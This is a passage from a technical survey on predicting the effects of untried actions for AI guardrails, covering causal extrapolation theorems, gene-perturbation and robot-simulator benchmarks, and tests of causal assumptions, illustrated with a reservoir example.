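Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, describe such systems with interventional factor models. In these models, the probability of an outcome x is proportional to a product of factors, and each factor depends on only some of the actions. For the reservoir, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ stand for the spillway, the gates and the pumps, and suppose there are two factors:

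p(x; a₁, a₂, a₃) ∝ f₁(x; a₁, a₂) × f₂(x; a₂, a₃)

We need to know only that no factor includes both the spillway and the pumps, not what the factors are.

To predict the effect of (1,1,1), start by comparing (1,1,0) with (0,1,0). The gates are open and the pumps are off in both, so f₂ cancels:

p(x; 1,1,0) / p(x; 0,1,0) ∝ f₁(x; 1,1) / f₁(x; 0,1)

This ratio shows what opening the spillway does when the gates are open. Since f₁ doesn't depend on the pumps, the ratio must be the same when they are running. Multiplying it by the distribution for gates and pumps gives

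p(x; 1,1,1) ∝ p(x; 0,1,1) × p(x; 1,1,0) / p(x; 0,1,0)

Suppose x records whether the water falls below a warning mark by the next morning. This happens 20% of the time with the gates alone, 40% with the gates and pumps, and 50% with the gates and spillway. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1 for the water falling below the mark and 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.375 for its staying above. Dividing by their sum so that the probabilities add up to one gives a 1/1.375, or 72.7%, chance that the water falls below the mark with all three. The pumps multiply the odds of this by 2.67 and the spillway multiplies them by 4, and the formula applies both multipliers to the gates' original odds of 1 to 4.

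Now suppose the spillway, the gates and the pumps all discharge into one channel, which backs up only when all three are in use. The model then needs a third factor, f₃(x; a₁, a₂, a₃). Let f₃ equal c if the setting is (1,1,1) and the water falls below the mark, and 1 otherwise. The odds of success in (1,1,1) become 2.67c. The probability is still 72.7% if c = 1, but it is 21% if c = 0.1 and 96% if c = 10. All three values of c fit the experiments equally well because c affects only (1,1,1), which nobody has tried. The data therefore no longer support the old formula's prediction of 72.7%, and testing all seven other settings wouldn't change that.

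Those seven experiments would be enough if every pair of actions shared a factor but no factor contained all three. The formula would then multiply four of the recorded distributions and divide by the other three. If every factor contained only one action, the operators would need only one experiment per action and one with everything off. To test whether any set of experiments is enough, Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues check whether a system of linear equations has a solution.

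Factor models don't require a causal diagram, and they allow hidden causes and feedback loops. But they require every setting to have the same set of possible outcomes. If the embankment never failed in any experiment, the formula gives zero divided by zero for the probability that it fails in (1,1,1). If failures are possible but very rare, the operators need a huge number of trials to estimate the ratios, which is a serious limitation for a safety check.

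The formula also applies to all the variables in the model at once. If x includes both the height of the river and the water level in the reservoir, the operators have to predict them jointly and then add up the probabilities. Applying the formula to the water level alone can give a wrong answer, even if the factors are right.

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested their method on a network of signalling proteins with four possible interventions and a gene network with ten. They trained on data with no intervention and with each intervention alone, then predicted the other 11 combinations for the proteins and all 45 pairs for the genes. Neither source had data on joint interventions, so the team built simulators and used their output as the ground truth.

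A standard machine-learning method with no knowledge of the structure did surprisingly well on the gene network, performing about as well as linear regression. It did worse on the proteins because the effects of the interventions were further from additive. The simulators had the assumed structure built in, so the tests show that the method that assumes this structure can estimate joint effects when the assumption is true, but not whether the assumption is true of real cells.

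### Adding up separate effects

Developers may have experiments on one action at a time and records of what people did when left alone. In general, these data don't determine the effect of imposing several actions at once. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) proves this with two models that share a hidden coin toss. In both models, people take the first action exactly when the coin lands heads. They sometimes take the second action too, but only if they took the first and the coin landed heads. In one model, the outcome requires both actions, heads and some luck. The other model is the same except that the outcome doesn't require the first action.

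In the recorded data, nobody takes the second action without the first, so the two models look the same. Imposing the first action doesn't distinguish them, because people still never take the second without it. Imposing the second doesn't either, because the outcome requires heads, and people who get heads take the first action anyway. The models do differ if an experimenter forces everyone to take the second action and forbids the first. The outcome then never happens in one model, but happens a quarter of the time in the other if the luck also has a probability of one half.

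Kekić and colleagues show that the joint effect is identifiable if each action makes a separate contribution to the outcome and the contributions add up:

Y = f₁(A₁, C₁) + f₂(A₂, C₂) + … + noise

Here C₁ is a hidden factor that influences the first action and the outcome, C₂ does the same for the second action, and so on. The functions can have any shape, and earlier actions can influence later ones. For two actions, the decomposition in their proof implies

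E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂]

where E stands for the average.

Suppose a company advertises by email and on websites, and tends to target people who would have spent more anyway. Customers who get both kinds of advertising spend $10 on average. When the company sends emails at random but chooses the recipients of web advertising as usual, customers who get both spend $8. When it randomises the web advertising instead, they spend $9. Email targeting therefore accounts for $2 of the original $10, and web targeting accounts for $1. If the company randomised both, customers who got both would spend 8 + 9 − 10, or $7.

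This calculation fails if a single hidden factor, such as income, influences both kinds of targeting. It also requires that some customers in each of the three datasets got both kinds of advertising. More generally, Kekić and colleagues assume that the same combinations of actions can occur in every dataset and in the joint experiment. Their theorem can therefore cover a combination that nobody has imposed, but only if it has occurred. They suggest that knowing something about the shape of the functions can sometimes make up for combinations missing from the data.

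If some actions may interact or share hidden causes, experimenters can put them in a group and impose them together. The theorem then requires additivity only between groups, and it needs one experimental dataset per group. For example, two experimental datasets would be enough for five actions in groups of two and three.

Kekić and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated systems, all additive, with five actions each. Its errors were close to those of a model trained on joint experiments, and well below those of models trained on records alone or on all the available data without distinguishing their sources. But it needed more than ten times as much data as the model trained on joint experiments to reach similar accuracy.

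Kekić and colleagues warn that real effects may not be additive. They cite ecological research in which threats to species reinforced one another, so additive models underestimated the risk of extinction. A safety check that made the same assumption would approve combinations that are more dangerous than they look.

Assuming that two actions "don't interact" also isn't enough, because this can be true on one scale and false on another. In the reservoir example, adding the changes in probability gives 40% + 50% − 20%, or 70%, while multiplying the odds gave 72.7%. If the success rates for the gates with the pumps and the gates with the spillway had been 70% and 80%, multiplying the odds would give 97%, and adding would give an impossible 130%. When neither answer is impossible, experiments on the parts can't show which scale is right.

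### Beyond the recorded range

Suppose the operators never opened the gates beyond 50% and the agent wants to open them to 80%. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study this kind of problem with a model in which

Y = f(X) + noise

where hidden factors may influence both X and the noise. Let X be how far the gates are open and Y how far the river below them rises. Even if the developers know f perfectly up to 50%, they can't predict what happens at 80% if f could be any continuous function. Whatever curve they choose, and however large an error one names, some continuous function fits all the data and makes their worst-case error larger than the best possible one by at least that much.

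The developers can predict f outside the recorded range if they can restrict it to a class of functions whose values inside the range determine all the others. Two such classes are quadratic functions and smooth functions that continue in a straight line outside the range. Suppose the river rises by 4X² metres for X up to 0.5, so that it rises by 1 metre when the gates are half open. If f is quadratic everywhere, opening the gates to 80% raises the river by 2.56 metres. If f continues in a straight line after 50%, the rise is 2.2 metres. The records fit both assumptions, even though the predictions differ.

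A weaker assumption gives a range. If the engineers know that opening the gates by another ten percentage points never changes the river's height by more than 0.7 metres, the river at 80% will be between 1.1 metres below and 3.1 metres above its normal height. If they also know that opening the gates further never lowers the river, the range narrows to between 1 and 3.1 metres above normal.

Christiansen and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. Suppose f never changes faster than K per unit of X, and the new action is set independently of the hidden factors and is at most a distance δ from the recorded range. Then the extra squared error is at most 4δ²K², so doubling δ quadruples the bound. For the reservoir with the weak embankment, the engineers might not be able to name a useful K, because draining it slightly faster could make the embankment collapse.

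These results also assume that the developers can learn f inside the recorded range. If hidden factors influence both X and Y, the developers need something like an instrument, a variable that affects X but has no other connection with Y. For example, repairs that forced the operators to adjust the gates at arbitrary times could serve as an instrument.

When the agent controls X only indirectly, the developers also need to know how its action changes X. For example, the agent might set the voltage of a motor that moves the gates. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the effect of the voltage on the gates could be any continuous function, predictions for new voltages can fail no matter how much data the developers have. When hidden factors influence both the gates and the river's height, this is true even if the developers know that the height depends linearly on the gates' position.

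### Hidden variables that have already moved

A new magnitude of an action may produce a situation that has already occurred in another way. Suppose the harm to fish in the river is the square of the river's distance, in metres, from its usual height. The operators have used the gates to raise the river by between 0 and 1 metre, choosing the amounts without regard to the weather. Rain and drought change the height by a further random amount with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the gates raise the river by a metres, the average harm is a² + 1.

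The agent now proposes to raise the river by 3 metres, so the true average harm would be 10. A straight line through the two ends of the recorded range, where the harm is 1 and 2, predicts only 4. But heavy rain has sometimes raised the river this high when the gates were barely open. The developers can learn from those periods how height affects the fish, then apply the composition formula with height as the intermediate variable.

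Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, extend this idea to hidden variables. They call the problem Rep4Ex and describe it with four variables: the action A, the hidden state Z, the observations X and the outcome Y. The developers might see only camera images of the river, for example, and not its height. The equations are

Z = MA + V

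X = g(Z)

Y = ℓ(Z) + U

where M is a fixed matrix, and V and U are random. V and U can depend on each other, so hidden factors may influence both the state and the outcome, but neither can depend on A. The action affects the average state linearly, while ℓ, the effect of the state on the outcome, can be a complicated curve. The effect of a new action a\* is

E[Y | do(a\*)] = E[ℓ(Ma\* + V)]

This works because V is assumed to have full support, so random variation alone can bring the state near any value. The method extrapolates to new values of the action without having to extrapolate ℓ.

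Knowing only the average outcome for each recorded action isn't enough to predict the average outcome of a new action. Saengkyongam and colleagues construct two systems that have the same average outcome for every action between 0 and 1 but different averages for actions between −3 and −2. The observations X supply the missing information.

To recover the hidden state, the method trains an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress the observations and then reconstruct them. It adds a penalty when the average compressed state doesn't change linearly with the action. Under further technical conditions, an encoder that satisfies this constraint and loses no information recovers Z up to an affine transformation, which can rotate, stretch and shift it. The team proves that this is enough to predict the effects of new actions. After training, the method computes the part of each state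 that the action doesn't explain and uses it to correct for hidden factors.

The team tested this in simulations that satisfied the equations. First, they checked whether the encoder could recover two or four hidden variables from ten observed ones, using 1,000 observations. As they strengthened the action's effect, the recovered state came to match the true one almost perfectly, up to an affine transformation, while standard autoencoders did much worse.

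They then trained on 10,000 observations to predict the outcomes of new actions. In one set of tests, the effect of a single hidden variable z on the outcome was −2z + 10 sin z. The training actions lay between −γ and γ, where γ was 0.2, 0.7 or 1.2. An ordinary neural network that predicted outcomes from actions failed outside the training range. Rep4Ex's predictions improved as the range grew and were nearly perfect at γ = 1.2.

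Other tests used 2, 4 or 10 hidden variables and as many action variables. The coordinates of the training actions were all between −1 and 1, and those of the 100 test actions were all between −3 and −1. Over ten repetitions, Rep4Ex had far smaller errors than the ordinary network and did about as well as a version given the true hidden variables.

Even with full support, a log can contain very little data on the conditions that a new action makes common. In the fish example, if the agent raises the river by 3 metres, the river will be more than 3 metres above its usual height half the time. In the records, it is that high at most 2.3% of the time. Developers with a short log would have to guess the harm at those heights, even though the theorem guarantees that they could learn it from an infinite log.

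The method also fails if the action affects the outcome without going through Z, or affects Z in an unknown nonlinear way. If the nonlinear effect is known, one can transform the action first. The rapid drain would fail the full-support condition if nothing else had ever produced such high water pressure in the embankment relative to the water level outside.

### Shifts in a hidden state

Biologists often want to predict how cells will respond to a new mixture of drugs or a new dose. They usually can't measure the same cell before and after treatment, because measuring it destroys it. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) therefore deals with predicting the distribution of responses in a population of cells. It assumes that each treatment shifts a cell's hidden state:

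treated state = untreated state + Wa

where a lists the doses and W is an unknown matrix. Suppose one unit of the first drug shifts the state by (2, 0) and one unit of the second by (0, 1). One unit of each then shifts it by (2, 1), and three units of the first shift it by (6, 0). The same assumption covers new combinations and new doses.

The paper proves that sufficiently varied treatments determine the hidden state and the treatments' relative effects up to an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation. This ambiguity is harmless, because rotating the state and the shifts together leaves the predictions unchanged. The assumption itself may be wrong, however. For example, if the first drug has already blocked all its targets at one unit, tripling the dose won't triple the shift.

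Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, explain what several of these results have in common. In their framework, an action changes the distribution of hidden "concepts" c, which in turn produce the observations. They compare each action a with a reference action a₀ by means of the quantity

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

Suppose two models agree on the observations for every recorded action. Yi and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, one can translate the hidden concepts of one model into those of the other so that these quantities match for the recorded actions. The models also agree about a new action if and only if the same translation makes these quantities match for that action.

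Nothing guarantees this if the effect of each action can be set separately, because one could then change the effect of the new action without changing the effects of the recorded ones. To rule this out, Yi and colleagues assume that a fixed list of numbers φ(a) describes each action, and that the quantities depend linearly on this list, apart from a term that doesn't involve c. The data then determine the effect of a new action if its list is a weighted sum of the lists for recorded actions, where the weights add up to one and can be negative.

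With two drugs, φ(a) can be the pair of doses. If biologists have tried (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), then the new treatments (1,1) and (3,0) are both covered, because (1,1) = (1,0) + (0,1) − (0,0) and (3,0) = 3 × (1,0) − 2 × (0,0).

The reservoir calculation follows the same pattern. The spillway and the pumps can each interact with the gates, so the list for each setting needs the five entries a₁, a₂, a₃, a₁a₂ and a₂a₃. The list for (1,1,1) equals the list for (0,1,1) plus the list for (1,1,0) minus the list for (0,1,0). Since the rule concerns logarithms of probabilities, this means multiplying and dividing the probabilities themselves, as in the original formula. If the spillway and the pumps can also interact with each other, the list needs the entry a₁a₃, which is 1 for the new setting and 0 for the other three, so the equation no longer holds.

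Limiting how many actions can interact at once can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Ten on-off actions have 1,024 possible combinations. If actions interact only in pairs, Yi and colleagues' result requires data on 56 of them: no action, each action alone and each pair. If groups of three can also interact, the number rises to 176.

Their theory assumes that the concepts have the same possible values under every action. It therefore excludes interventions that fix a hidden concept at a single value, which the do-operator often represents, but it covers many that shift a distribution or replace it with another.

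### What the theorems require

| Result | New action | Data | Main assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional factor models | Untried combination | Experiments on enough other combinations | Known limits on which actions interact | All three outlets overload one channel |
| Additive outcome models | Several actions imposed at once | Records, plus an experiment on each action | Contributions add up, with separate hidden causes | Threats to a species reinforce one another |
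| Restricted functions | Larger or smaller amount | Enough to learn the effect inside the recorded range | Values inside the range determine those outside | Embankment collapses beyond a threshold |
| Rep4Ex | Larger or smaller amount | Actions that vary independently of hidden factors, with observations and outcomes | Linear effect on a hidden state that varies widely by itself | Nothing else has produced the same soil pressure |
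| Additive latent shifts | New dose or mixture | Populations under varied treatments | Doses shift a hidden state in proportion | Drug has already blocked all its targets |
| Concept modulation models | New values or combinations | Observations under enough recorded actions | Known description of actions, with linear effects on log probabilities | Missing interaction in the description |

Most of these results require data from past experiments, or from actions that varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The original reservoir logs contain neither. If developers put the raw flood rates from such logs into the formula for the new combination (1,1,1), the prediction would be confounded too.

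None of the theorems covers an entirely new kind of action, such as digging a channel around the embankment. Christiansen and colleagues note that prediction can become impossible for a kind of action that never appeared in training, because such an action may push the variables it affects outside their recorded range.

Developers could describe the channel as another way to release water, but the theorems would then apply only if the channel affects flooding solely through the rate of outflow, an assumption called an exclusion restriction.

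## How models have done on actions held out of their training

Developers can test how well a model predicts the effects of new actions by removing every record of certain actions from its training data, then comparing its predictions with what those actions did. This is a harder test than holding back random records, which leaves other examples of the same actions in the training data. The results for the withheld actions should come from experiments, because with observational data the same confounding could affect both the model and the test, making a wrong prediction look right.

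### Genes and pairs of genes

Cell biology has produced some of the largest tests of this kind. Biologists can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn a chosen gene's activity up or down. One experiment can do this for hundreds or thousands of genes, usually one per cell, and measure how active the other genes in each cell become. The changes are assigned to cells largely at random, so the results show the effects of interventions.

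*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple alternatives. Five were foundation models, already trained on data from large collections of cells. The first test used an experiment on leukaemia cells that had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

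The baseline added the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If turning up one gene doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up another triples it, the baseline predicts that turning up both will multiply it by six. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this baseline, which used no data on pairs.

Adding the separate effects of altering two genes can't show when the genes interact. In about 4% of cases, a gene's response to altering two genes together differed clearly from the sum of the separate effects. None of the deep models found these interactions better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells. The models rarely predicted synergy, in which the combined effect is larger than that sum, and correct predictions were even rarer.

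The second test used single genes that were absent from the training data. The simplest baseline predicted the same result for every new gene, which was the average over all the genes in the training data. No deep model consistently beat this baseline.

One linear model beat all the other approaches. It described each gene by what had happened when biologists reduced its activity in another type of cell. Data from these other interventions were much more useful for predicting interventions than a large set of ordinary cell observations, which helped only a little. But the intervention data also made the task easier, since the withheld genes were now new only to the type of cell being tested.

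Predicting the average response from training can work well because many actions cause similar responses. Suppose that 90 of the 100 genes that react most strongly always move in the same direction, whichever gene biologists turn down, and the other ten are equally likely to go up or down. A model that ignores the action can get the direction right 95% of the time. *Systema* found that such averages performed about as well as three established models on unseen genes, across ten datasets. One of those models was GEARS, which *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* had originally compared with weaker baselines on single genes, including one that predicted no change.

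*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the improvement over the training average. In one test on retinal cells, a fairly simple statistical model learned from 871 genes and predicted the effects of turning down 218 others. Across six such splits, it got the direction of the 100 strongest responses right 2.3 percentage points more often than the training average did, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.2. It showed no gain in a set of leukaemia cells, and a third dataset was too small to tell whether there was one.

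Huang and colleagues also found that shuffling a model's predictions among the genes does not change some popular scores. A model can do well on such a score by predicting how many genes will respond strongly, without identifying which ones. Similarly, a guardrail might correctly estimate that one action in fifty is dangerous but be unable to identify which one to block.

### What changed in 2026

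The newest results are better. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* sorts predictions by how much of the achievable accuracy a simple baseline reaches. Across nine datasets, baselines came close to solving about 40% of the cases and did poorly on about 30%. Three deep models beat the baselines on this harder group. They recovered which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much. Overall averages had hidden this because easy cases dominate most test sets.

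On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind published *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a language model trained first on 564 million cells and then on experiments with 15,905 different genetic changes, drugs and other treatments. The model predicts how a response will differ from the average response. Across 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

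The researchers also used CellGemma to look for ways to make thyroid cancer cells more vulnerable to engineered immune cells. The model ranked 15,000 compounds and the effects of turning down each gene in the genome. They then tested candidates that were absent from the training and evaluation data. Some of the compounds worked, though their effects varied between cell lines.

A search for drugs, however, can tolerate many wrong predictions, because experiments will rule out the compounds that don't work before anyone relies on them. Suppose 1% of compounds work, and 20 of a model's top 100 do. Even with 80 wrong entries, that shortlist contains 20 times as many working compounds as a random 100 would on average. When a guardrail wrongly approves an action, no later test catches the mistake before it does harm.

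Two public competitions each tested many methods on a shared set of withheld experiments. In the first, entrants received data on the effects of turning down some genes in human embryonic stem cells and predicted the effects of turning down others in the same cells. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all models did worse than a naive baseline on average error, one of the three scores. Leading teams concentrated on the other two, one of which tended to rise if a team exaggerated its predictions.

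In the second competition, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants predicted the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines. They saw only untreated cells from each line but could use any other data. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that biologists had already turned down 298 of the 300 test genes in other cells. The competition therefore mainly tested how well entrants could transport known effects to new cell lines, and the leading teams whose methods are known all started from real experiments in other cells.

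The models' predictions were too similar across cell lines. In the organisers' analysis of the top ten models from the validation round, the predicted responses to turning down the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured responses. The models also predicted too many effects. Turning down a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others significantly, but the winning model's median prediction was about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the organisers, said that the models did not yet add much to the measurements from another cell line.

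### Robots in generated video

A robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's movements based on its camera images. Testing a policy on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous, so developers have begun to test policies inside video models.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested robot policies in Veo, Google's video generator. They trained Veo further on recordings of robots so that it could predict what four cameras would see after a given series of movements. A policy chose movements based on the generated video, the model generated what came next, and this cycle repeated for eight seconds. People then judged whether the robot in the video had completed its task. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot.

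Evaluating policies in the simulator is a better test of it than predicting recorded video, because each policy chooses its own movements instead of repeating recorded ones. In familiar scenes, the team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones.

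They then changed the scenes by laying a coloured cloth on the table, adding small or large soft toys as distractions, or having the robot handle an object that was missing from the policies' training data. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would reduce performance the most, followed by a new background. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86 across the four kinds of change, but four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time. With new objects, every policy did so badly that the simulator could hardly tell the policies apart.

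Predicted success rates can also be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. Suppose a simulator gives three policies success rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, and the real rates are 50%, 70% and 90%. The ranking and the correlation are perfect, but each prediction is 30 points too low. The Veo simulator also underestimated success. This kind of error can make a policy look safer than it is, because a simulated robot that fails too often may not cause harm that the real one would.

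The team did find dangerous behaviour in the simulator. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot did the same. These cases show that the simulator can reveal unknown hazards, but not what share of hazards it misses, which a guardrail's developers would need to know.

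These tests mainly introduced new scenes and objects. The robot still made the kinds of movement that its policies had learned from human operators. The simulator did poorly at simulating contact between the gripper and objects, especially small ones, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. This weakness would affect predictions of unusual actions that depend on the details of contact, such as prying something open.

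Yu and colleagues' June 2026 survey lists at least nine robot world models whose developers reported how well policies' success in the model correlates with their success elsewhere. Yu and colleagues caution that this correlation depends on which policies the developers compare and how they judge success. A simulator may easily distinguish a good policy from a very bad one but fail to rank two good ones. Many world models also look accurate when they predict from real footage but become much less accurate when they have to continue from their own predictions.

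### Experiments described in words

A language model can forecast an experiment's results from a written description. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 to answer as the participants would have under each treatment, and calculated predicted effects from its answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects.

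GPT-4 might have read about some of the experiments, so the team looked separately at those still unpublished when its training data ended. The correlation for these was 0.90, which simple recall can't explain. The treatments weren't necessarily new in every sense, though, since an unpublished experiment on a political message may closely resemble dozens of published ones.

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, then tested it on experiments outside that collection. Some gave a familiar task a new story, others changed the structure of the task, and one came from a different field. Centaur predicted people's choices in these experiments better than the model the team built it from.

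Predictions of laboratory results also need strict baselines. Some researchers use language models to predict whether a gene's activity will rise or fall after a genetic change. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen found that a majority vote over a gene's known results was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated test sets, though its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. A language model that scores 75% on a curated set may therefore only be predicting each gene's usual result.

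These results support an optimistic argument about world models that learn from very broad data. Text contains many reports of what happened when people tried something, including clinical trials, repair manuals and accident investigations. A model trained on these reports can learn from the results of actions as well as from observations. For example, engineers have described slides in other dams after the water fell quickly, and a language model trained on their accounts could predict the danger of the rapid drain.

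But the model still has to apply a reported effect in a new setting, and the 2026 cell competition shows how easily that can go wrong even with careful measurements. Texts also omit the outcomes of some actions, because people rarely try actions that look disastrous or pointless and don't always write about failed attempts.

### What capable agents must have learned

The optimistic argument has some mathematical support. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, summarises two theorems from papers with some of the same authors. According to the first, from 2024, agents learn a world model if they can adapt to a large enough set of changes in their environment. According to the second, from 2025, they learn one if they perform well enough on a diverse enough set of simple goals.

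In the 2024 theorem, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a reward. Someone may intervene on the environment, for example by making storms more common, and the agent chooses a policy for each intervention. If it chooses the best policy for every intervention in a large class, its policies reveal, in almost all environments, the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that influences the reward. If its policies are only nearly the best, they reveal both approximately.

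The theorem also requires that changes in the environment can change which decision is best, and that the decision doesn't affect any other cause of the reward. An agent that decides whether to evacuate the town satisfies the second condition, because evacuating people doesn't change the weather or the water level. An agent that controls the gates doesn't satisfy it, because the gates affect whether the town floods, and floods affect the reward. The 2024 theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of action that a guardrail has to evaluate.

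The 2025 theorem does allow actions to change the environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, that the rules stay the same, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Let P be the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. To extract P from the agent, one can offer it a choice between two goals:

- try a in s many times, and reach s′ at most k times;
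- try a in s the same number of times, and reach s′ more than k times.

A capable agent pursues the goal that is more likely to succeed. If one raises k step by step, the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k is close to the expected number of successes, and this reveals P. Suppose the agent can handle goals made up of n successive parts, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

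√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and n = 201, this estimates a probability of 50% to within five percentage points and a probability of 1% to within about one point. In the second case the error can be about as large as the probability itself, so the estimate is of little use if the 1% is the chance of a disaster.

By the theorem, the agent's choices reveal the flood risk of a rapid drain if it is good at choosing between goals such as "drain the reservoir rapidly 200 times with at most ten floods" and the opposite. To know that it is good at this, developers would have to test it on rapid drains or already know the risk. An agent that is entirely wrong about rapid drains could still do perfectly on every goal that doesn't require one. The theorem implies that such an agent must fail at some goal, but nobody may have tested that goal.

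The theorems are correct, and they show that broad competence can't rest on recorded correlations alone. But they assume the competence that a safety case would have to establish. Good predictions of the operators' logs don't establish it, because a model can match those logs whether it puts the flood risk of a rapid drain at 1% or 90%. The theorems also assume that every state can be reached from every other, which fits dangerous actions poorly because many of the outcomes a guardrail should prevent can't be undone.

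Bellot and colleagues examine what one can infer about an agent that is competent only in the environments where people have observed it. Its behaviour there puts bounds on how strongly it would prefer one action to another after the environment changes, but usually doesn't determine what it would do. The bounds are sometimes tight enough to rule an action out, and they are the best available without further assumptions, such as a causal diagram.

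### From the withheld actions to the next one

If a developer randomly selects 300 actions from a larger collection to hold out of training, and the model makes no serious mistakes about them, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it makes serious mistakes about fewer than 1% of the actions in that collection. This conclusion doesn't depend on a causal diagram or a theory of how the model works. But it applies to the next action only if that action is effectively another random draw from the same collection.

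This is often a fair assumption for a biologist who wants to turn down one more gene in the same cells, but less so for a drug or for the same gene in a different tissue. *VCBench* (2026) notes more generally that a score's meaning depends on how closely the test conditions resemble the training data. An AI agent chooses its proposals for a purpose rather than at random, and if it plans with the same world model, it will tend to choose actions whose value the model overestimates.

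The next action may also be one of the hard cases. In *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, these were mainly genes whose effects were unlike the typical effect in the dataset. Which genes were hard to predict depended on the cell type, so a list from one cell type wouldn't serve for another. Dangerous actions often have atypical effects too. If a model correctly predicted the effect of every withheld outflow rate up to the operators' maximum, engineers would have good reason to trust its predictions for other rates in that range. The accuracy of its prediction for the rapid drain would still depend on whether the embankment behaves as it did before.

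## Testing the assumptions against data already held

A forecast about an untried action depends on assumptions, such as an exclusion restriction or a limit on how actions interact. Some of these assumptions have consequences that data can contradict, typically that two variables are independent given a third, or that two expressions built from different probabilities are equal. Pearl and Bareinboim expect every causal model to come with a list of such consequences. Developers can check them against records and experiments they already have, before anyone takes the new action.

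### Independences implied by a causal diagram

To find out which independences a diagram implies, one uses a rule called d-separation. A path is any route along the arrows from one variable to another, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables S blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- a variable in S sends out an arrow along the path;
- two arrows on the path meet at a variable outside S, and none of that variable's effects is in S either.

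If S blocks every path between two variables, they must be independent among cases with the same values of S.

The second condition is less obvious. If someone set the reservoir's gates by coin toss, the gates and the weather would be independent. But among periods that ended in a flood, 86% of those with open gates would have had a storm, compared with 80% of those with closed gates. Arrows from both the gates and the weather point to floods, so looking only at floods makes the two correlated.

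The original diagram of the reservoir has an arrow between every two of its three variables, so it implies no independences and would fit any records. To get something testable, the developers have to add variables and leave out some arrows. Suppose the logs include storm warnings and the weather that followed, and the developers assume that the operators responded only to the warnings. The gates and the weather should then be independent among periods with a warning, and also among periods without one. If the operators opened the gates in 60% of the storms that came without a warning but in only 10% of the calm periods without one, the assumption is false, and the operators probably had another source of information, such as a view of the sky.

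Even if the independence holds, the diagram may still be wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example is a chain, Z → X → Y, which implies that Z and Y are independent given X. The reversed chain, Y → X → Z, implies the same independence, but changing Z affects Y only in the first chain. The test can also miss an unrecorded common cause. If the operators opened the gates whenever the ground was soaked, and soaked ground made floods more likely, the gates and the weather could still be independent given the warnings.

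Independence tests also have limited power, which is the probability of detecting a false assumption. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), Shah and Peters consider tests of whether two variables are independent given a third that varies continuously, such as the water level. Suppose a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the true distribution. They proved that, however large the sample, such a test has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular dependence, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

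No two periods have exactly the same water level, so a test has to compare periods with similar levels. In principle, the tenth decimal place of the level could carry all the information that links the other two variables. Those variables would then be independent given the exact level, but we could not distinguish this from a real dependence using any finite log.

Investigators get around the theorem by assuming that relationships change smoothly with the level. Shah and Peters's test predicts each of the two variables from the third and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It can falsely detect dependence if the predictions are poor, and it misses any dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated. The theorem doesn't apply to the storm warnings, since a long log contains many periods with a warning and many without.

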